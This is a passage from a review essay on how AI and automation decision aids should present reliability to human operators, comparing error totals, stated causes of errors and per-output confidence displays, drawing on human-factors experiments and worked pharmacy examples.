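An older experiment supports the same conclusion. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1986 study by Arkes and others in which participants looked at three grades on a student's report card and judged whether the student had made the honours roll. They had a simple rule, to answer yes if there were two or more A's, which was right 70% of the time. The experimenters warned one group that people who tried to beat the rule did much worse. Most participants departed from it anyway and scored lower than if they had followed it. They departed from it more when they received feedback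 during the task, perhaps because seeing the rule fail made them think they could do better.

### Errors that operators can see for themselves

In the condition that worked, students could not see what the aid had answered on any slide. Few operators could do their jobs that way. A pharmacist has to know which bottle the aid flagged, and a soldier has to know where the possible target is.

Once operators can see the aid's answer, the display no longer controls which errors they notice. If the aid passes a bottle of white tablets whose label describes blue ones, a pharmacist who looks inside knows at once that it has failed. A designer can withhold the official verdict, but that hides only the subtle errors that the pharmacist would have missed. Errors are therefore hardest to keep out of sight when they are obvious, and the researchers themselves say that obvious errors are the ones that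 destroy trust.

This advice is easier to follow when the decision is whether to use the automation at all. A pharmacy manager considering whether to install the aid, or a crew considering whether to run a pump on automatic for the next shift, can decide from totals alone. Study 2 tested something close to this, since it measured one choice made after the task. It did not test whether totals help a person who must accept or reject each answer as it comes.

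Liang and colleagues did study people in that position. They told participants that an aid was right 70% of the time, gave them training and summary feedback that let them assess their own skill, and showed them the aid's recommendations. Each participant judged either whether mammograms showed cancer or which way a cloud of dots was moving. The researchers chose an aid that would be worse than most people on the easier items and better on the harder ones. Working alone, the typical participant was right about 95% of the time on the easier items and 52% on the harder ones, which is close to guessing. Participants mostly ignored the aid on the easier items and relied on it on the harder ones.

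This was the right strategy. If half the items are easy and half are hard, a typical participant is right about 74% of the time when ignoring the aid, 70% when always following it, and about 83% when using it only on the hard items. Someone who had to choose once between relying on their own judgment and relying on the aid, without seeing its individual answers, could not have done better than about 74%.

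These participants used an imperfect aid sensibly while they could see its recommendations, so concealment is not always necessary. But the hard items felt hard to them, so they knew when to turn to the aid. Many operators lack this advantage. In the soldier task, for example, a student who has missed a well-hidden soldier may feel quite sure that the slide is empty.

Totals have not always changed behaviour either. In *Does feedback increase decision aid use among hiring professionals?*, participants made 20 hiring decisions, for which they could use a formula, and received feedback on the accuracy of their own predictions, the formula's, or both. No type of feedback had a significant effect on how much they used the formula. Twenty decisions may be too few to reveal a difference in accuracy, but many professionals would make no more than that in months of work. *The Belief Update Gate*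 (2026), a study of people working with AI, identifies several points where feedback can fail. People may not revise their stated belief about the AI, may revise it too little, or may revise it but still rely on the AI as before. A designer who checks only whether operators have understood the totals would miss the last failure.

### What a total leaves out

A running total changes more and more slowly as the record grows. Suppose an aid has been right on 950 of its first 1,000 cases and then, after a change in the drugs that the pharmacy stocks, is right on only 70 of the next 100. Its accuracy has fallen from 95% to 70%, but the running total has fallen only to 92.7%. On the Royal Majesty, a running total would have misled the crew. If the GPS had previously worked without interruption for three and a half years, its total would still have been about 99.9% when the ship ran aground after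 34 hours of wrong positions.

Counting only recent cases can reveal a decline sooner, but a short count varies more by chance. An aid with a constant accuracy of 90% will make four or more errors in about 13% of runs of 20 cases. Its display would then show 80% or less, and the operator might lose trust in an aid that had not changed. A count over the last 100 cases is steadier but takes longer to reveal a real decline. The designer has to decide whether undue distrust or a late warning is worse, and can reduce the problem by showing a recent total beside the long-term one.

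Totals can also hide a cluster of failures. Suppose 12 of the pharmacy aid's 20 errors involved one kind of tablet, which filled 20 of the 200 bottles. The aid is right on only 40% of those bottles and about 96% of the others. A pharmacist who knows only that the aid is 90% accurate will trust it too much on that kind and slightly too little on the rest. Separate totals for each kind of tablet would solve this, but the counts would be smaller and less reliable. If a kind fills only one or two bottles, its total effectively shows single errors.

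Running totals can also reveal single errors if they update after every case. If the count of errors rises from 12 to 13 just after a case is settled, the operator knows which case the aid got wrong. To prevent this, the designer has to update the totals in batches, perhaps every 50 cases. But then an aid that starts to fail just after an update may go on failing for nearly 50 cases before the numbers change. A separate alarm for sudden faults would help, and it would be consistent with the argument for totals.

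An operator who sees neither single outcomes nor totals may learn very little about how reliable the automation is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which AI assistants with better or worse records tried to persuade people. When people were told the truth after each trial, their reliance came to reflect how reliable the assistant was. In a second experiment without that feedback, an assistant's record did not affect how persuasive it was at the end, and people's ratings of good and bad assistants hardly differed. People were still more easily persuaded when the assistant argued for the truth, but that advantage did not grow with experience, so it probably came from the arguments rather than from trust. The second experiment is evidence against withholding outcomes and showing nothing instead, but it did not test whether showing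 totals would have restored the link between record and reliance.

### Responsibility for errors the operator never saw

An employer who hides errors from operators usually still holds them responsible for the result. If the pharmacist accepts a wrong bottle because the aid approved it and a patient is harmed, the employer will ask why nobody checked. The pharmacist could fairly answer that the aid had failed on the same tablet a dozen times and the display had shown only "90% correct". People are normally to blame for a mistake only if they knew, or could have found out, that they were running the risk, and here the designer knew about the risk and chose not to tell the pharmacist.

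The designer's motive makes this worse. Every display omits some information for lack of space, but here the designer omits errors because operators might respond to them by using the aid less. An operator who discovers this may well wonder what else is missing, and could come to distrust both the totals and the aid.

In 2026, a German court rejected Google's defence that users knew not to trust its AI-generated search overviews blindly. Google had been sued over false statements in the overviews, and the court found that the reader had received no indication that the content was unreliable (*Healthy skepticism in AI*, 2026). The case concerned a company's liability to the public rather than an employee's liability for using a tool. A prominent error count would itself be an indication of unreliability, so the ruling counts much more against displays that show no errors than against those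 that show totals.

Defenders of totals can reply that a total shows how often the aid fails, because it includes every error, while preventing operators from drawing a false conclusion from a memorable case. If seeing 20 separate failures leads pharmacists to reject an aid that would have halved their errors, the full record has left them with a less accurate belief than the total would have, and patients are exposed to errors the aid would have prevented. On this view, operators are entitled to the information that helps them decide well, and extra detail does not always do that.

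The reply is good when the operator's responsibility is to choose between using the aid and working by hand. A pharmacist who adopts the better method because of accurate totals has acted reasonably, even if a particular bottle turns out wrong. The reply is much weaker when the operator's job is to catch the aid's mistakes, because operators can't watch for a weakness they have never heard of, and an average doesn't show them where to look.

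An employer could meet much of the objection by telling operators that the display shows totals and why, letting them consult the log of single errors when they are not doing the task, and assigning someone else to read that log regularly. Operators would then be responsible for how they used the information they had, and the employer would be responsible for passing on any pattern in the log. If the log showed that the aid kept confusing two white tablets, the employer would have to warn the pharmacists about those tablets, even if it never showed them the individual bottles.

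## The view that errors should be shown with their causes

A pharmacist who knows that the aid confuses two white tablets knows which bottles to check. Supporters of showing errors with their causes want operators to know this much about every failure that someone can explain. They accept that showing an error without its cause can do harm. If the aid passes a wrong bottle for no apparent reason, it might do the same with any bottle, so the pharmacist has grounds to doubt all 200 of its answers. If the pharmacist knows that two tablets look alike to the aid's camera, the same error gives reason to doubt its answers on those tablets but little reason to doubt the rest.

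In the earlier example, 12 of the aid's 20 errors involved one kind of tablet, which filled only 20 of the 200 bottles. A pharmacist who knows this can check those 20 bottles by eye and follow the aid on the other 180. A pharmacist who is right 80% of the time will make about 4 errors on the 20 bottles, and the aid will make 8 on the others, so the total falls from 20 to about 12. This assumes the tablet is no harder for a person than any other. If the pharmacist is right on only 40% of those bottles, as the aid is, the total stays at 20.

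### Before the error or after it

Operators can learn about the cause of an error before or after the error happens. A warning lets them act before anything goes wrong. But it can cover only weaknesses the designer already knows about, and operators have to remember it when the relevant case turns up, perhaps months later.

An explanation given after an error concerns a real failure, and the operator receives it while deciding what to make of that failure. But the harm may already be done, and somebody has to find the cause first. The explanation helps with future errors only if the same condition could recur and the operator would recognize it. If a technician finds that a power cut corrupted last night's results, the pharmacist can reasonably keep trusting the aid but has learned nothing about which bottles to check today.

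### A reason that fitted good and bad aids alike

In Study 3 of their 2003 paper, Dzindolet and colleagues again had students look for soldiers in photographs, and told some of them why the aid might err. Those students trusted the aid more and relied on it more. When the aid was better than the student, the explanation eliminated the disuse that the researchers had seen in their earlier studies. But trust and reliance rose just as much when the aid was worse than the student, so the explanation also produced misuse.

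Explaining why an aid makes errors can excuse them. For instance, a program that searches for human-shaped contrasts could plausibly mistake a shadow for a soldier. That explanation applies equally to an aid that makes this mistake on 20 slides and one that makes it on 80, so students could not use it to tell a good aid from a bad one. It also would not have helped them much with a single slide, since most terrain has shadows and they saw each slide only briefly.

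With running totals, operators could have told the two aids apart, which is a good argument for showing causes alongside totals rather than in place of them. The total would help them decide whether to use an aid at all, and the causes would help them decide when to doubt it.

### A warning about white trucks

Two driving-simulator experiments from 2019 measured how trust changes when an automated car fails. The car could overtake by itself on a motorway while the participant, who was still responsible for supervising it, played a game on a tablet. When the car malfunctioned, it gave a signal, slowed down and stopped at the roadside. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each overtaking manoeuvre.

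The first experiment had 31 participants, 16 of whom experienced a malfunction halfway through the drive. All of them had experienced one during practice, but without an explanation. The second had 47 participants in four groups, with or without a malfunction and with or without detailed information beforehand. The researchers told the informed groups that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. These groups also experienced such a stop during practice. The others heard only that the car would switch to a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

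| Participants who met a malfunction | Trust before it | Trust just after it | Trust one manoeuvre later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: practice but no reason (16 people) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second experiment: neither practice nor reason (11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment: both practice and reason (12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust hardly dipped among the people who had received the warning. They also didn't trust the system significantly less before the main drive, when the informed groups averaged 5.19 and the others 5.33. This is some reassurance for designers who fear that admitting a weakness will scare users away.

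However, the groups were very small, and the researchers tested each group's dip separately without testing whether one dip was larger than the other. The informed groups also had both the reason and the practice, so the second experiment can't show which mattered. In the first experiment, practice without a reason did not prevent a dip, which suggests the reason mattered, but the two experiments differed in other ways.

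The benefit was also brief, because trust recovered within one manoeuvre even among people who had been given no explanation. By the end of the second experiment, trust among people who had experienced a malfunction was 5.90 for those who had been warned and 5.96 for those who had not. Everyone used the same car, so the experiments could not show whether a warning would have raised trust in a worse car, as it did with the soldier aid.

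Drivers can see a white truck coming, so this warning could have helped them choose when to pay attention. The researchers measured trust but not whether drivers looked up from their game when a white truck appeared ahead, which would have been a better test of the warning's value.

In the first experiment, drivers also trusted the car less after it prompted them to take over because it had reached the limits of the conditions it was designed for. Trust dipped after the first prompt and then recovered. It fell again after the second and had not recovered when the drive ended soon afterwards.

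### A limit that nobody could see

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of warning in a larger experiment. XAI, or explainable AI, is AI that comes with some account of its outputs. In the experiment, 418 people in the UK saw an AI's assessments of 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each photograph came with a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable the assessment was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it most. Participants rated their trust in each assessment and estimated its accuracy, and the most accurate 10% of them could earn a bonus.

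Each participant received one of five introductions. One group saw no examples of the AI's work. Three others saw examples in which it was confident, examples in which it was unconfident, or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion.

People who learned of this limitation trusted the assessments more than people who had seen no examples, even though it is an alarming thing to learn about a medical device. Their trust averaged about 73 out of 100, compared with 67. Much of the difference may have come from the examples, since people who saw one example of each kind but weren't told of the limitation averaged about 71, which did not differ significantly from either figure. The differences on a general questionnaire about trust in the system disappeared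 once the researchers allowed for how trusting people had been at the start and other factors.

Ventura and colleagues also compared people's trust with several measures of the AI's actual performance. The set of 15 cases a person happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, and the introductions explained about 3% more. Part of the cases' effect is arithmetic, because the AI's measured performance depended on which cases the person saw. But the introductions clearly had little effect, and there was no evidence that people's judgment improved over the 15 cases.

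The limitation was real, but participants could not tell which cases it affected. A person looking at one photograph cannot know whether the assessment would have changed if the camera had been tilted a little, so the warning gave no reason to trust the AI less in any one of the 15 cases than in another. The warning might have been more useful with a second step, such as taking three photographs and distrusting the AI if its assessments disagreed.

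### Reasons for an answer

Many AI systems explain their answers, but they usually explain why the system gave a particular answer, whether or not it was right. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Hoffman of 34 such systems. The review treats diagnosing failures as a separate kind of explanation from describing the AI's reasoning, and it found that most of the systems gave only shallow explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), in its review of experiments, makes a related distinction between cues about a whole category of cases, such as a description of where an AI tends to fail, and cues attached to a single output.

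Showing operators the reasons for an answer might also help them reject it when the reasons are bad. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), set up a task in which bad reasons should have been easy to spot. They asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from their CVs, with the help of an algorithm's score for each. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a chart of how five features, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. When the score was wrong, the chart was wrong in the same direction. In one case, the chart showed the final grade greatly lowering the score of an applicant whose CV gave an above-average grade, so anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have found the error.

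The charts had the opposite effect. People who saw them felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.58), but they stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who had no charts. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. The analysis was exploratory, although the researchers had noted in advance that explanations might persuade people instead of informing them.

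*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found something similar when people could switch from their own judgment to an AI's suggestion. When given written explanations, people without experience of AI switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). People with experience of AI did better with the same explanations, switching 36.9% of the time when the AI was wrong and 51.1% when it was right. But with bar charts, even the experienced people switched slightly more often to wrong suggestions (59.0%) than to right ones (53.0%).

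These results show that a plausible explanation can increase reliance without improving judgment, as in the soldier task, and an explanation of an error can be just as plausible. They aren't direct evidence against showing causes, though, because none of the explanations identified a condition under which the AI tends to fail.

The stated cause of an error can also be false. Afroogh and colleagues point out that many explanations come from a simpler model that imitates the original, so they may not reflect what the original computed. If a pharmacy's supplier blames errors on white tablets when worn labels are the cause, pharmacists will check the wrong bottles and trust the ones that need checking more than they did before. A designer who does not know the cause would do better to report only what the errors had in common.

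### Operators left to find the cause themselves

Without an explanation, operators may settle on causes of their own. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared stock, sympathetic and explanatory apologies by chatbots for their mistakes. In participants' comments on a factual error, about 12% attributed it to the user's input and about 11% to gaps in the AI's knowledge. Someone who blames the input will rephrase the question, while someone who blames the AI's knowledge will look the answer up elsewhere. However, the study examined which apologies people preferred, and they may well prefer one that doesn't help them catch the next mistake.

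People also don't necessarily act on a pattern in the errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid to use an AI tool that made its errors on either easier or harder tasks. The researchers expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more, because they would make the tool harder to predict. People used the tool less when they saw more errors, but whether the errors fell on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference to reliance. This is a reason not to assume that predictable errors do less damage to trust. It is also a reason to point out the pattern explicitly, since people seem to have responded more to the number of errors than to where they occurred.

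### What the explanation has to contain

To help an operator discriminate between good and bad answers, an explanation has to name a condition that the operator can recognize in the case at hand, before accepting the answer. The pharmacy could use this wording:

> The aid often confuses small round white tablets with one another. It was wrong on 12 of the last 20 bottles of these tablets and 8 of the last 180 bottles of everything else. If the tablets are small, round and white, read the code stamped on them before you accept the aid's answer.

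The pharmacist can see at a glance whether the tablets are small, round and white. The second count also matters, because without it a warning about one kind of tablet might suggest that the aid never fails on the others. Separate rates for false alarms and misses would add detail, but the pharmacist would have more figures to read. The method in the last sentence is better than looking again, which would help little if the tablets also look alike to people.

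A supplier might instead write:

> The aid recognizes tablets by comparing images. Differences in lighting and appearance can occasionally cause errors. This is normal for such systems, and we keep improving its accuracy.

This text does not tell the pharmacist which bottles to check, because all tablets vary in appearance. The supplier of an aid that made 60 errors could print the same words. Every sentence may be true, and the text may reassure a pharmacist who has just seen the aid fail.

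## The view that displays should show the system's confidence in each output

Supporters of showing system confidence want the software to find doubtful cases and mark them before the operator acts. They argue that a past record describes the aid as a whole, but the operator has to decide about each case, such as a bottle on a pharmacy counter. A warning about small white tablets helps only if the pharmacist notices that the bottle contains them, and many doubtful cases have no feature that a person could recognize.

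After the Royal Majesty's receiver lost the satellite signals, a confidence display could have marked every position as doubtful, whereas a running total would have misled the crew.

Marking doubtful outputs might also prevent undue distrust. An operator who sees the aid fail on an output marked "60% likely to be right" has little reason to trust the aid less, because about four in ten such outputs should be wrong. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* (Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch, 2021) reports some support for this from a study in which 32 people dismantled vehicle batteries with a virtual robot. Accurate spoken feedback from the robot preserved people's trust when a failure was to be expected, and made no difference when the robot worked reliably.

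### Seventy answers to accept and thirty to check

Suppose an aid gives 100 answers and marks 70 of them as high confidence and 30 as low. On average, 95% of the high-confidence answers and 60% of the low-confidence ones are right. The operator can follow the aid throughout, or follow it on the 70 and decide the other 30 by hand:

| What the operator does | Right among the 70 | Right among the 30 | Total right |
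|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 66.5 | 18 | 84.5 |
| Takes over the 30 and is right on 80% of them | 66.5 | 24 | 90.5 |
| Takes over the 30 and is right on 55% of them | 66.5 | 16.5 | 83 |

Taking over the low-confidence cases therefore improves accuracy only if the operator is right on more than 60% of them. An operator who is right on 80% of all cases may be right on far fewer of these, because a smudged label is hard for a person to read as well as for a camera. The designer can measure operators' accuracy on low-confidence cases, or give them a better method for those cases, such as reading the code stamped on the tablet.

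An operator who accepts all 70 high-confidence answers will still miss the three or four that are wrong.

### When the figures deserve belief

All this assumes that the displayed confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the outputs are right. For example, 80% of the outputs marked 80% should be right. Trust calibration concerns the operator's attitude, and accurate confidence figures do not guarantee it.

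Operators can get fewer cases right if they rely on confidence ratings that are too high or too low. An operator who is right 80% of the time would get 80 of 100 cases right without the aid. If the aid is overconfident and only 75% of its high-confidence answers are right, the operator gets 76.5 right by accepting those answers and deciding the other cases alone. If the aid is underconfident and 85% of its low-confidence answers are right, the operator gets 90.5 right by taking over those cases, but would get 92 right by accepting all the aid's answers.

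Overconfidence is common in neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, according to Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*. A standard way to measure miscalibration is to sort the outputs into bands by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n<sub>m</sub> / n) × |accuracy<sub>m</sub> − confidence<sub>m</sub>|

Here n is the number of outputs and n<sub>m</sub> is the number in band m. Accuracy is the share of outputs in the band that are right, and confidence is the average figure shown for them. If the aid in the example showed 95% for its high-confidence answers and 80% for the others, the error would be 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.20, or 6 percentage points.

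Nizri and colleagues trained a network to forecast rain and measured an error of 8.9 points in its confidence figures. They then applied isotonic regression, which compares the figures with outcomes in cases set aside for testing them and replaces them with more accurate ones in the same order. The error fell to 0.8 points, while the network's accuracy stayed at about 80%. Somebody has to keep a full record of outcomes to make such a correction, even if operators never see the record. The correction can also go out of date, for instance when a pharmacy starts to stock new drugs.

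Good calibration is not enough. An aid that marked every answer in the example "84.5%" would be perfectly calibrated, but the operator could not tell from the figure which answers to doubt. To give useful figures, the system needs some evidence of which cases are hard.

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, built a simulated robot whose stated confidence depends on how well its sensors agree. The robot scouts buildings for danger and can add a message such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment" to its verdict. It calculates the figure from the combined readings of a camera, a microphone and a chemical sensor. One version had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, and its confidence fell when the other readings conflicted with the camera's. But if the gunmen kept quiet, the microphone might not pick them up, and the figure could stay high while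 the robot was wrong. In a test with 160 people, robots that gave confidence figures or reported what their sensors had detected gained more trust and achieved better team performance than robots that gave only a verdict.

In other settings, designers have struggled to produce a confidence figure. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a prototype display for fighter pilots who supervise an automated dogfight. It showed the estimated chance of winning within the next 30 seconds, but the developers found this estimate hard to compute and concluded that it would be useful only if it was reliable. The software also reassessed the fight so often that they had to slow the changes to a rate pilots could follow.

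### Pilots and ice

The best-known experiment in favour of this view concerns ice on aircraft. In an earlier icing study, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the icing condition, and nine had a display that told them what to do. Accurate information from either display helped. When the information was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display gave commands. Pilots with an aid therefore needed some way to tell, during the approach, whether to believe it.

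McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested the effect of showing operators a system's confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and handle icing. The researchers told 15 of them only how reliable the system was overall. The other 15 saw a continually updated display of its confidence. According to Taylor, this display showed the current level and how it had changed over time.

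The pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. One plausible reason is that they knew when a diagnosis was doubtful, whereas pilots who knew only that the system was usually right had less reason to try something else. The pilots who saw the updated confidence also estimated the system's accuracy more precisely than the other group, even though the researchers had told that group the system's overall reliability.

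This is a direct comparison between confidence in each output and the kind of information that a total provides, and confidence did better on both results and beliefs. The comparison does not show whether the benefit came from the current level or the trend. It also tested only one aid, and its result depends on how well that network's confidence distinguished good advice from bad.

### Alarms with more than two levels

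An ordinary alarm hides how strong the evidence is, because it either sounds or stays silent. A graded alarm has two or more thresholds and shows which of them the evidence has passed. In the earlier example where only 10 of 200 bottles were wrong, the aid raised 28 alarms, 19 of them false. Suppose the designer adds a higher threshold, at the average amount of evidence that a wrong bottle gives, and labels alarms above it "urgent". Half of the wrong bottles will pass it, but only about one right bottle in 200. The 28 alarms then divide as follows:

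| Alarm | Bottle is wrong | Bottle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 5 | 1 |
| Caution | 4 | 18 |

The pharmacist now knows that an urgent alarm is probably true and a caution probably false, although the aid is no better than before at telling wrong bottles from right ones. For all 28 alarms together, the predictive value, or the share of alarms that are true, was about a third. The pharmacist still has to check the cautions, since they include 4 of the 10 wrong bottles, but a quick look at the label might be enough if it would reveal the error.

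Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, asked 41 students to judge whether simulated radar images contained a target. After each image appeared for one second, an aid showed its confidence that a target was present, as 75%, 50% or 25%. Targets were present in those proportions, so the figures were well calibrated. The students' use of the advice clearly varied with the aid's confidence. With high-quality images, they reported a target on about 18 of 24 images marked 75%, 13 of 24 marked 50% and 8 of 24 marked 25%.

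However, the students also raised more false alarms as the displayed confidence increased. They reported a target on 63% of the empty images marked 75%, compared with 26% of those marked 25% and 36% when they had no advice. Spain and Bliss regard this as a drawback of showing confidence, and compare it to automation bias. Part of the increase is reasonable, because an operator should need less evidence to report a target when one is likely to be there. Also, only 6 empty images were marked 75%, against 18 marked 25%, so the number of false alarms was about 4 at 75% and 5 at 25%.

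A better criticism is that the students combined the advice poorly with what they saw. They were right on about 70% of the images marked 75%, and about the same share of those marked 25%, according to a rough calculation from these averages. They could have been right on 75% of both without looking at the images, by reporting a target whenever the figure was 75% and none whenever it was 25%.

The researchers' description of the aid also affected the students' answers, even though the percentages on the display meant the same under either description. With low-quality images, students reported a target on about 20 of the 24 images marked 75% if the researchers had described the aid as highly advanced, and on about 18 if they had described it as obsolete.

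### Displays of how close a system is to its limits

Designers can help operators anticipate failures without calculating a probability. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, can brake only so hard, and rain can make its radar fail. In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) added a small screen to the dashboard of a driving simulator. It showed a yellow shape that grew as the driver closed on the car ahead. Dashed lines marked the point at which the system would reach its braking limit, about a third of the car's full braking power. In rain, the shape faded as the radar became less reliable, and it froze when the radar failed. The screen helped drivers predict what would happen next, which is the purpose of the highest transparency level described earlier.

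Some of the 24 drivers had this display and the others had none. In heavy traffic, where the car ahead often braked harder than the system could, drivers with the display braked more often and sooner than those without it. They had no collisions, while drivers without the display had five. A few drivers could account for all five, but the differences in braking also suggest that the display helped.

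The display made no significant difference to braking in rain, where drivers seldom used cruise control and so met few failures. With or without the display, drivers relied on the system less at a given level of failure when conditions were improving than they had when conditions were getting worse. In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues describe this lag as typical of trust in automation and warn that it could leave trust seriously mismatched with a system's reliability when that reliability changes quickly. A continuous display shows the system's current state, but people may still respond partly to what happened a few minutes ago.

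*Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) later compared continuous information with separate warnings in experiments with 48 drivers. Drivers with continuous information relied on cruise control more appropriately, understood it better and more often acted before a failure became serious. A display that combined visuals and sound worked better than either alone. This is evidence against sounding an alarm only after the system fails, when the driver has little time to respond.

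A robot experiment produced less favourable results for continuous displays. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), people guided a robot whose reliability changed along the way, and some saw an indicator of the robot's confidence in its sensor data. The indicator changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot but not how much they trusted it, so trust ratings alone would not have shown the indicator's effect.

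In the slides *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco, a member of the team, reports that people with the indicator divided control better but had a higher workload and switched control back and forth more often. Yanco advises giving feedback only when the robot is failing. The comparison is weak, though, because the groups were small and differed in age. The 12 people without the indicator were 37 on average, and the 16 with it were 22. A summary of the wider project on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, also reports that feedback raised workload, but adds that it can improve trust.

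### People who had the figures but used them poorly

The main objection to this view is that people may not use confidence well even when it is accurate. Signal detection theory gives a standard for comparison. If an operator and an aid err independently and each gives graded evidence, the ideal way of weighing the two together has a sensitivity of:

d'<sub>team</sub> = √(d'<sub>operator</sub>² + d'<sub>aid</sub>²)

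In the first pharmacy example, with 100 wrong bottles and 100 right ones, the aid's d' was 2.56 and the pharmacist's 1.68. The ideal team would have a d' of about 3.06 and make about 13 errors, compared with 20 for the aid alone. To reach that level, whenever the aid's evidence and the pharmacist's own impression disagreed, the pharmacist would have to go with the stronger of the two.

Bartlett and McCarley's *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019) found that people fell well short of this ideal. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. In two experiments, the aid gave its answer along with the strength of its evidence, as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In a third, it expressed confidence in words, with or without a graphic. Participants did about equally well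 with every format, and their results matched those of some of the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, again found that people with an aid consistently performed below the best possible level.

All of Bartlett and McCarley's formats included confidence information, so these results do not show that it is worthless. They are evidence that changing how confidence is displayed, for instance from a percentage to words, will not by itself teach people how much weight to give it. It may also matter that people judging dots give only one answer, so they must weigh the evidence correctly the first time. A pilot whose first response to icing fails can try another, so even a rough sense that the aid is doubtful is useful.

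Nizri and colleagues tested whether better-calibrated figures change what people do. They showed 150 online workers rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 decided whether to approve loans, first alone and then after seeing a network's estimate of how likely the borrower was to repay. Some people saw the network's original figures and others saw corrected ones. Correcting the figures barely changed how closely people's decisions followed them and did not change their ratings of trust.

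The way the researchers measured decisions may explain part of this. They correlated the figures with people's actions, and isotonic regression keeps the figures in the same order, so the day with the highest chance of rain before the correction still has the highest chance after it. Someone who cancels more readily when the figure is higher will therefore show a similar correlation with either set, even if the corrected figures help them choose the right days to cancel. The experiment is stronger evidence that people do not notice calibration than that calibration does not help them.

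Nizri and colleagues also adjusted the corrected figures for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people act as if high probabilities were lower than they are and low ones higher:

w(p) = p<sup>γ</sup> / (p<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>γ</sup>)<sup>1/γ</sup>

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight people give it, and γ sets the strength of the distortion. With γ at 0.71, a value from a survey of Americans, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. The researchers reversed this distortion before showing the figures, so an 80% chance appeared as more than 90%. In both tasks, people's decisions then followed the figures significantly more closely than they did with calibration alone.

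But those figures are no longer calibrated. An operator who kept count would find that outputs marked above 90% were right only 80% of the time, and might stop believing the display. Closer agreement with the figures also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. However, Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and others in which exaggerating an AI's confidence made people's final decisions more accurate, so exaggeration may help, at least until operators discover it.

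In a 2020 experiment by Zhang and others, confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in an AI but were not enough to improve joint decisions. Improvement also depended partly on whether people had enough knowledge that the AI lacked to make up for its errors. Similarly, in the example of the 30 low-confidence answers, an operator who is right on only 55% of them does worse by taking over, even with a good understanding of the confidence marks.

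### Cues that appear only when they are needed

These experiments showed two weaknesses of continuous displays. People may see the figures and carry on as before, and monitoring the figures takes effort. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) instead proposed a system that monitors the operator's choices and shows a cue only when they suggest too much or too little trust.

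Their definitions use three probabilities. P<sub>auto</sub> is the chance that the automation will do the task successfully, P<sub>man</sub> is the chance that the operator will do so by hand, and P<sub>trust</sub> is the operator's estimate of P<sub>auto</sub>. The operator's estimate of P<sub>man</sub> amounts to self-confidence.

- **Over-trust:** P<sub>trust</sub> is higher than the operator's self-confidence, but P<sub>man</sub> is higher than P<sub>auto</sub>.
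- **Under-trust:** P<sub>trust</sub> is lower than the operator's self-confidence, but P<sub>man</sub> is lower than P<sub>auto</sub>.

The system cannot observe the operator's estimates, but it can infer which is higher from what the operator does. Okamura and Yamada assume that P<sub>trust</sub> is higher than self-confidence if the operator chooses the automation, and lower if the operator works by hand. The system then only has to determine whether the automation or the operator is actually better at that moment.

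They tested the method online with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either used the drone's automatic inspection or examined the photograph themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather, but after the sixth checkpoint a thunderstorm reduced this to 50%. An indicator on the screen showed the drop to everyone. In four of the five groups, a cue also appeared when a participant chose automatic inspection in the storm after having done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. The results cover the 116 participants who completed at least 15 checkpoints:

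| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
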